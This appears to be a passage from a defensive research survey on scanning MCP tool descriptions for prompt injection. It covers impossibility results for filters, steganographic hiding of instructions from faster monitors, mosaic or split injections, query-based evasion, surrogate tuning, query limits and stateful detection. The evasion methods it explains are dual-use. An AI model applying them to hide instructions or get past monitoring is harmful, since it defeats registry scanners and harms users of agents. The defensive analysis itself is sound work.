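Two further papers argue against filtering by meaning in general. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property. Texts can contain programs, or instructions that amount to programs, so no filter can always tell whether a text describes forbidden behaviour.

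Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and read texts of limited length. They use malware detection to argue that the problem remains hard in practice. But malware detectors are still useful, and the theorem rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake. A scanner can also reject any description too complicated to analyse. Some honest developers would then have to rewrite their descriptions, but a tool description rarely needs to contain a program.

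Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its output, and the user may know how to reverse it. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that sees only the output must allow everything or nothing. This proof concerns outputs and relies on encoding, so it has little bearing on readable tool descriptions. An agent would also need to know how to decode the text, and if the description contained the decoding instructions, the scanner could read them too.

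The argument about splitting requests is more relevant to paraphrasing, because each piece can be in plain language. A user who wants a harmful program asks for its parts in separate conversations, then combines them. Each part has innocent uses, and the filter never receives the whole request. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Even a filter that allows only two different outputs lets a user extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model can follow the necessary instructions. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user must usually know how the parts fit together, which limits the practical risk.

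An attacker could likewise spread an instruction over several tool descriptions. The agent reads them all in one context, so it might combine the pieces without knowing that it is helping the attacker. A scanner that judged each description separately could pass every one. But the defender, unlike the filter in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, can scan the complete set of descriptions that the agent will read. The defender would have to repeat the scan whenever the user adds a server or a description changes.

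Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control what untrusted text can affect. ROPE's rule for payments is one such control.

### Hiding a message from a faster filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that some prompt filters must fail. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

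The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver must square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Somebody who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For example, with n = 33 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 16. Somebody who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 directly. Real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits and far more squarings.

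A harmful prompt can hide an encrypted message in its choice of words. When a language model draws its next word at random, a choice between two equally likely words uses one random bit. The attacker replaces the random bits with an encrypted message and a puzzle whose solution gives the key, both of which look random. The resulting text is as natural as any innocent prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and follows the instructions in it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect that the message exists.

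No ordinary agent reads text this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, citing the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. They also prove stronger versions, in which the attack defeats any filter with a realistic amount of computing time. These versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, and an attacker with that much control over an agent would have little need for a poisoned tool description.

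The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model is reasonable for a service that checks every prompt. It is less reasonable for tool descriptions, because a registry can scan a description once for all its users and could run a model as large as the agent's. The prompt must also be long, because it has to carry at least two cryptographic numbers, and numbers of this kind usually have about 2,000 bits each. If each token hid three bits, the text would need well over 1,000 tokens, far more than most tool descriptions contain.

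Ball and colleagues also prove that filters that edit a prompt before passing it on can fail if the hidden message survives the edits, as a robust watermark would. The defender can still use stronger edits, and Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that enough rewriting will remove any watermark. Rewriting every description neutrally should therefore destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, though not necessarily an instruction in plain language.

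The more modest practical lesson is that a small scanner can miss meaning that a capable agent picks up from the same text, even without cryptography. Li and colleagues' detectors flagged more of MCP-ITP's descriptions when run on a stronger model.

### Existence and ease of attack

Nearly every detector makes mistakes, so some unwanted text will get past it. An impossibility theorem can prove that such text exists without showing how hard it is to find. If one rewording in 20 both passed a scanner and worked on the agent, an attacker would have an even chance of finding one within 14 tries. If the share were one in a million, the same chance would take about 700,000 tries.

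Tests of actual attacks, such as Nasr and colleagues' long searches and AutoDojo's much shorter ones, are better evidence about this difference. The successful attacks used readable text and ordinary language models, without hidden ciphertext or an agent built to decode it.

### When few descriptions are malicious

A scanner can become impractical well before an attacker can evade it every time. Suppose a registry contains 10,000 tool descriptions, 50 of them malicious, and its scanner has a false positive rate of 1%. The scanner wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,950 benign descriptions. The table shows the effect of rewording that cuts the detection rate from 95% to 20%.

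| | 95% detected | 20% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious descriptions flagged | 47.5 | 10 |
| Honest descriptions flagged | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 9% |
| Malicious descriptions passed | 2.5 | 40 |

With the weakened scanner, one alarm in eleven is for a malicious description, down from about one in three. Reviewers examine only a quarter fewer descriptions but find far fewer malicious ones. Users also learn less from a clean result, because 0.4% of the descriptions that pass the weakened scanner are malicious, compared with 0.5% of all descriptions before the scan.

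When TV is 0.2, Sadasivan and colleagues' bound implies that no detector can catch more than 21% at this false positive rate, so the 20% case is already close to the limit. If attackers could bring their descriptions that close to honest ones, a better scanner would barely improve the results in the table. The registry would need evidence from outside the text, such as the tool's code or its publisher's history.

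The 1% rate is also optimistic for some scanners. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions and 44% of attack scenarios. At those rates, this registry would get about 740 alarms, and only 3% of them would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about professors who check hundreds or thousands of assignments for watermarks, where even a low false positive rate would lead to false accusations. Retraining a detector on paraphrases can make this problem worse if the detector then flags more harmless text. In the registry, raising the detection rate from 20% to 40% would add 10 correct alarms, but if the false positive rate also rose from 1% to 2%, there would be about 100 more false alarms.

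## What a limit on queries changes

A registry that scans tool descriptions can limit how many answers it gives each publisher. This helps if an attacker has to submit many wordings before one passes and has no other way to learn which will pass.

### The chance that one of several tries succeeds

Suppose each rewrite has probability s of passing the scanner and still working on the agent. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

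P = 1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>

If each try has a 5% chance of success (s = 0.05), the chance of at least one success is 23% in five tries and 95% in 59. The table gives the results for other values of s.

| s | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2,995 |

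Limiting an attacker to five answers does little to protect a scanner that half of all rewrites can pass, but it makes a good scanner much harder to beat. If only a small share s of rewrites pass, the attacker needs about 3/s tries for a 95% chance of getting one through, so halving s doubles the number of tries.

The limit applies only to the scanner, so an attacker can first test rewrites on a private surrogate agent without using up queries. Suppose 20% of rewrites work on the agent and a quarter of those also pass the scanner, so that s is 0.05. An attacker who submits every rewrite needs 59 submissions for a 95% chance of at least one success. Submitting only the rewrites that worked on the surrogate raises the chance per submission to 25% and reduces the number needed to 11, if the surrogate behaves like the real agent.

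### Tries that fail together

In practice, attempts aren't independent, because one model's rewrites of the same instruction tend to resemble each other. A scanner that catches the first will probably catch the second. Some payloads may never get past the scanner, however they are worded.

Suppose half of all payloads can never pass, and each rewrite of the others has a 10% chance of passing. The average chance for a single try is still 5%, and an attacker with five tries succeeds 20% of the time, close to the 23% in the simple model. But an attacker with 59 tries succeeds only 50% of the time, instead of 95%. More tries would hardly raise that rate, so a limit of 59 barely hinders the attacker.

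The success rate of AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' automated attack, levelled off similarly against the detector PIGuard, rising from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. If every two rounds had offered an independent 26% chance of success, the rate would have reached 84%. The comparison is rough because AutoDojo's success rate is the share of test cases an injection works on, and the attack starts from existing ones.

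Feedback has the opposite effect, because it can make later tries more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 2% and doubles with each try, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 51%, compared with 10% if it stays at 2%. The simple formula therefore describes blind rewording better than rewriting guided by a detector's feedback.

An attacker can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. At five answers per account, 59 tries take 12 accounts. How much the limit hinders an attacker then depends on what the registry requires at signup. Requiring a verified phone number or a payment card makes accounts harder to open for attackers, but also for hobbyists who want to publish one honest tool.

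### What the theory of evasion by queries proves

Researchers studied query-based evasion long before language models could paraphrase. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many verdicts a spammer needs to disguise a message with as few changes as possible. They made these assumptions:

- The filter is fixed and gives only a verdict.
- It judges a message by a list of features, such as which words are present, and the spammer can query any combination of them.
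- The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes.
- Each change has a known cost, and the total cost is the sum of the changes.

A spammer who already has a message that passes the filter can send it without making any queries. Queries help the spammer find a passing message closer to the original sales pitch. Similarly, an attacker who rewords a tool description can easily get a harmless version past a scanner, but that version doesn't carry the payload.

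Lowd and Meek analyzed linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and flag the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If features can take any value, the attacker can start with a flagged message and change one feature at a time to match a message that passes, until the verdict changes. The last feature changed must matter to the filter. The attacker uses further queries to measure the other features' weights relative to it, then changes the feature that lowers the total most for the damage done to the message. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and that the result can be as close as the attacker likes to the least damaging change that passes the filter.

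If features are either present or absent, as words are, even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the classification is computationally hard in general. But when every change counts equally, an attacker can still use a polynomial number of queries to find a version that evades detection with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

No such guarantee holds for every kind of filter. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes only two messages, one of which the attacker already knows. If the attacker wants the other, finding it takes luck or an exhaustive search.

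They also ran their method against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words from one of three lists. The table covers only the runs in which the spammer found a starting point, which excludes 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

| Words available | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
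| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Using fewer words cut queries by about 90%, but the spammer had to change more of the message. A limit on queries can therefore reduce the quality of an evasive text without preventing evasion. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of spam could reduce the query counts considerably, so the counts aren't minimums. The filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, which few email users would accept.

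*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters for which either the flagged or the passed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that pass everything within a certain distance of a typical example. The attacker only needs to find an input that passes the filter and differs little from the original, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter's boundary.

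If the flagged set is convex and costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's work, the number of queries is at most:

Q ≤ L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

Here D is the number of features, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. L is the number of steps a binary search needs to narrow the minimum cost to the desired accuracy. For example, if a filter has 1,000 features and the attacker knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 16, L is 5 for getting within 10% of the minimum, and the bound is about 14,000 queries.

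A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to make in practice. If the passed set is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues' method needs a number of queries that grows roughly with the fifth power of D, the number of features. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> queries, before constant and logarithmic factors.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how they measure the size of a change. If they use straight-line distance and the flagged set is convex, the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features, D. Finding a change within a factor of two of the smallest one that evades detection can then take at least (4/3)<sup>(D−2)/2</sup> queries, or about 1.3 million for 100 features, unless the attacker already knows the minimum size to within that factor.

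Nelson and colleagues also prove that when the flagged set is convex, no method can guarantee a near-optimal result with fewer than D + 1 queries. For a detector that judged texts by a 1,024-number embedding, that would be 1,025 queries. But this limit is for the worst possible filter, and an attacker with luck or good guesses may need far fewer.

These results don't establish how many queries a modern scanner can safely answer. A neural network's decision boundary need not be convex, and a language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker may know only some of the features and must submit actual messages, not arbitrary points. Turning a chosen point back into a message is generally difficult. But the theory also leaves out an advantage for the attacker, who can have a language model propose fluent rewrites that are likely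 to keep the payload, without measuring the scanner's features.

### Where the feedback came from in the experiments

Studies differ widely in the number of answers and in where those answers come from. In the table, "real" means the detector that the attack was ultimately meant to evade.

| Method | Source of the answers | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek, word changes | Real filter | Median of 9,000 to 261,000 per message |
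| Shen and colleagues, TextFooler | Real filter | 207 to 329 per text |
| Shen and colleagues, copied filter | Real filter, then a private copy | About 5,800 to build the copy, then one per text |
| Sultana and colleagues, several models | Real classifier | Up to eight rounds per text |
| Cheng and colleagues, guided paraphrase | Detector run by the attacker | Up to 10,000 per 200-token text |
| Wang and colleagues, DEPO | Detector run by the attacker | 24,000 in training, then none |
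| Li and colleagues, MCP-ITP | Detector and agent run by the attacker | 15 to 20 rewrites per tool |
| Dai and colleagues, TSA | Agent run by the attacker | Up to 300 steps per tool |

A limit on queries to the real detector would affect only the first four methods, and some much more than others. If each account were allowed five answers, Lowd and Meek's attack would take 1,800 accounts in the case with the lowest median, and TextFooler would take 42 to 66 accounts per text. A search as short as MCP-ITP's would take three or four accounts if it queried the real scanner directly. Language models have therefore made this kind of limit less useful, because they can search by rewriting whole texts and don't have to test individual words.

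MCP-ITP doesn't need even those few accounts, because it tests its rewrites on the attacker's own detector. By default it makes 15 rewrites in three rounds, or 20 if the loop runs a fourth time, as the paper's pseudocode is written.

A limit on queries to the real scanner can't restrict a search run against a surrogate, so the outcome depends on how well the results transfer to the real scanner. Oracle, the stricter of the two detectors in Li and colleagues' tests, flagged at most 31% of the finished descriptions. A registry that used Oracle and allowed each attacker one submission would still let through about two-thirds of them. In the formula, tuning on a surrogate raises s before the attacker uses any queries.

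Transfer isn't always this good. Shen and colleagues tuned hateful texts on copies of moderation filters, and those texts evaded the real filters at most half the time. Building a copy required answers from the real filter, so a query limit can make the copy worse. But an attacker who starts from a general-purpose model, as MCP-ITP does, doesn't need to build a copy.

TSA makes a tool attractive to agents instead of hiding instructions. It uses no scanner feedback, and its search took an average of 273 seconds per task. Its success depends on whether its tool descriptions transfer between agents, not between scanners. They worked nearly as well on unseen agents as on the surrogate agent, while ToolHijacker's did up to 33 percentage points worse on one unseen agent.

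Limiting how many tools each publisher can list would also restrict TSA. When Dai and colleagues let the attacker offer three malicious tools instead of one, agents chose one of them 95% of the time. As with queries, though, an attacker could list the tools under separate accounts.

### What a defender can withhold

Keeping the scanner's model private prevents an attacker from calculating which changes will lower its score or running unlimited tests on an exact copy. It also makes a query limit enforceable, because the attacker can get the scanner's results only by querying it. An attacker can still tune text against another detector, and that text is more likely to evade the private scanner if it resembles public ones. A registry could reduce that risk by using its own training data or running the scanner on a stronger model.

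The registry can also withhold its score and reasons and return only a verdict. But an attacker can have a language model suggest the reasons privately, as Sultana and colleagues did in their attack on toxicity classifiers. Withholding reasons also hurts honest developers, who may not know which sentence caused a false alarm. The registry could send the reasons to a human reviewer and let developers appeal.

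Delaying each answer slows a search in which every rewrite depends on the previous result. If each answer takes a day, 59 rewrites made this way take about two months. But an attacker who doesn't use earlier results can submit all 59 on the first day, unless the registry also limits pending submissions. Delays also matter less when the attacker works in batches, as MCP-ITP does. It would need only three or four days even against a real scanner with this delay.

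Changing the scanner may help more than limiting queries to it. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today will be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues asked the same about a filter that learns while the attacker is querying it. A registry can retrain its scanner and recheck every published description. If each new version caught 30% of the remaining malicious descriptions, about 17% would survive five updates (0.7<sup>5</sup>). This assumes that each version makes different mistakes. Agents might also use a malicious tool many times before a later scan catches it.

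A registry must also decide what counts as a submission. If publishers can edit a description after approval without another scan, an attacker can get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a malicious one. If every edit counts toward a limit on scans, publishers may put off useful corrections. As a compromise, the registry could scan every edit, keep the previous version online until the new one passes, and return results more slowly to publishers who submit many flagged versions.

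### Detecting a series of related queries

An attacker who keeps resubmitting versions of the same text produces a series of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for such series instead of judging each query by itself. The paper dealt with images, where attackers search for small changes that make a classifier mislabel the image.

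Their system stores each user's recent queries and compares every new one with the k most similar:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖E(x) − E(x<sub>i</sub>)‖

Here E(x) is the embedding of the new image, and the sum covers its k nearest neighbours among the stored queries. If the average distance d(x) is below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account. It can close the account immediately, or wait for a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell what triggered the closure. Chen and colleagues measure the defence by how many accounts the attacker loses before succeeding, and assume that opening an account takes money or effort.

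The embedding model is trained to put similar images close together, because comparing pixels directly would let an attacker hide the pattern by rotating or shifting the image. The equivalent for text is an embedding of meaning, in which paraphrases of one payload should be close together even when their wording differs. The detector can then flag a user who keeps rewording the same payload, without having to classify the payload as malicious.

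Chen and colleagues also tested attacks designed to hide this pattern, using a technique they call query blinding. The attacker alters each query so that the series looks ordinary but the answers still reveal what the attacker wants to know. They report that the defence held. Because they invented both the defence and the attacks, their result is limited evidence about attacks by other people. It also comes from images, which an attacker can vary in many ways that text doesn't allow.

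False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for tool descriptions than for images. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order. But a developer whose description has been wrongly flagged will reword it and try again, which looks just like an attack. A threshold based on unrelated descriptions wouldn't account for this, so the registry would need to set the threshold from honest developers' revision histories.

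Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate may be too high if an alarm closes an account. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 harmless queries a day would raise about 100 false alarms daily. Chen and colleagues say that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that every defence of this kind has to trade detection against false alarms. They derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of embedding methods. Before this, developers had mostly chosen embeddings and thresholds by trial and error.

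Short searches are also hard to catch. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies Chen and colleagues' detector to another kind of attack, explains that the detector starts checking only after it has stored k queries and can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1. If k were 20, a search with 20 rewrites would end before the first check. With a smaller k, the detector would catch shorter searches but also flag more developers who had revised a description a few times.

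Spreading submissions across several accounts makes the pattern harder to see if the registry keeps a separate history for each user. Comparing submissions across all users would reveal more of it, but legitimate tools with the same function often have similar descriptions. The registry could compare only recently flagged texts with each other, which would reduce the number of comparisons with legitimate tools but still catch developers trying to fix false alarms.

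None of this affects an attacker who tunes the text elsewhere and submits it once. Chen and colleagues state that their method can't detect such attacks and suggest combining it with a classifier trained to resist transferred attacks. For tool descriptions, stateful detection would make direct searches harder and encourage attackers to use surrogate models, which MCP-ITP already uses.

### Which scanners can enforce a limit

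A query limit works only if the defender controls access to the scanner. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *MCP-SandboxScan* that most existing MCP security tools either inspect descriptions and code before use or monitor an agent's traffic through a proxy. With either kind, an attacker who can install the same product can test descriptions in a private setup.

Scanners often have several parts, and access can differ between them:

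- Rules that run on the user's computer, like those in the offline mode of Cisco's MCP scanner, give unlimited answers.
- A language-model judge costs money to run, but if its instructions are public and its model is commercially available, an attacker can pay for a private copy. The vendor of the model might notice the queries, but the registry wouldn't.
- A service on the scanner developer's own computers can count queries, require an account and keep its model private. The limit still has to apply across accounts, and a trial account may give an attacker all the answers needed for a short search.

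Operators who rely on a query limit should check whether it applies to each part of the scanner. If an attacker can run the patterns offline and only the judge is hosted, the attacker can remove everything the patterns would catch before sending the judge any queries.

Email filters had a similar weakness long before MCP. Nelson and colleagues note that a spammer can open an account with a public email provider and send test messages to it. Even if the provider offers no scanning service, the spammer learns the filter's verdict by checking whether each message reaches the inbox. A tool registry reveals the same information when it publishes one description and rejects another.

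The registry is the natural place for a limit because it receives every version that a publisher submits. A scanner on a user's computer typically sees only the version that the attacker chose to publish. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped existing MCP defences and found that most protect individual tools, with persistent gaps in registries and the rest of the supply chain. A query limit is useful only if the registry scans submissions.

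### Evasion at each number of queries

Neither Li and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues measured how the evasion rate increases with the number of queries to a hidden scanner. Both tested finished descriptions, so their results give only the evasion rate at the first submission. Shen and colleagues came closer when they varied how many of a toxicity filter's answers they used to build a copy of it, but they didn't test instructions for an agent.

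The full curve would show how much a limit is worth. The table gives evasion rates for two imaginary scanners.

| Scanner | First submission | After 5 submissions | After 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| B | 5% | 23% | 92% |

Scanner A would do better in a test with 50 submissions, but scanner B would do much better if the registry allowed only five. Reducing the limit from 50 to five would lower evasion by 69 percentage points for scanner B but only six for scanner A, because most attacks on A succeed on the first submission.

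A useful experiment would keep the scanner hidden from attackers and fix its false positive rate on honest descriptions, including revised ones. It would count an evasion only if the description also worked on an agent that the attacker hadn't used for tuning. Four groups of attackers would receive scores, reasons, verdicts alone or no feedback. Each group would get the same number of submissions, to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra tries. Each group would also need to be tested both with and without a surrogate detector at the start, and the results should include the number of accounts used.
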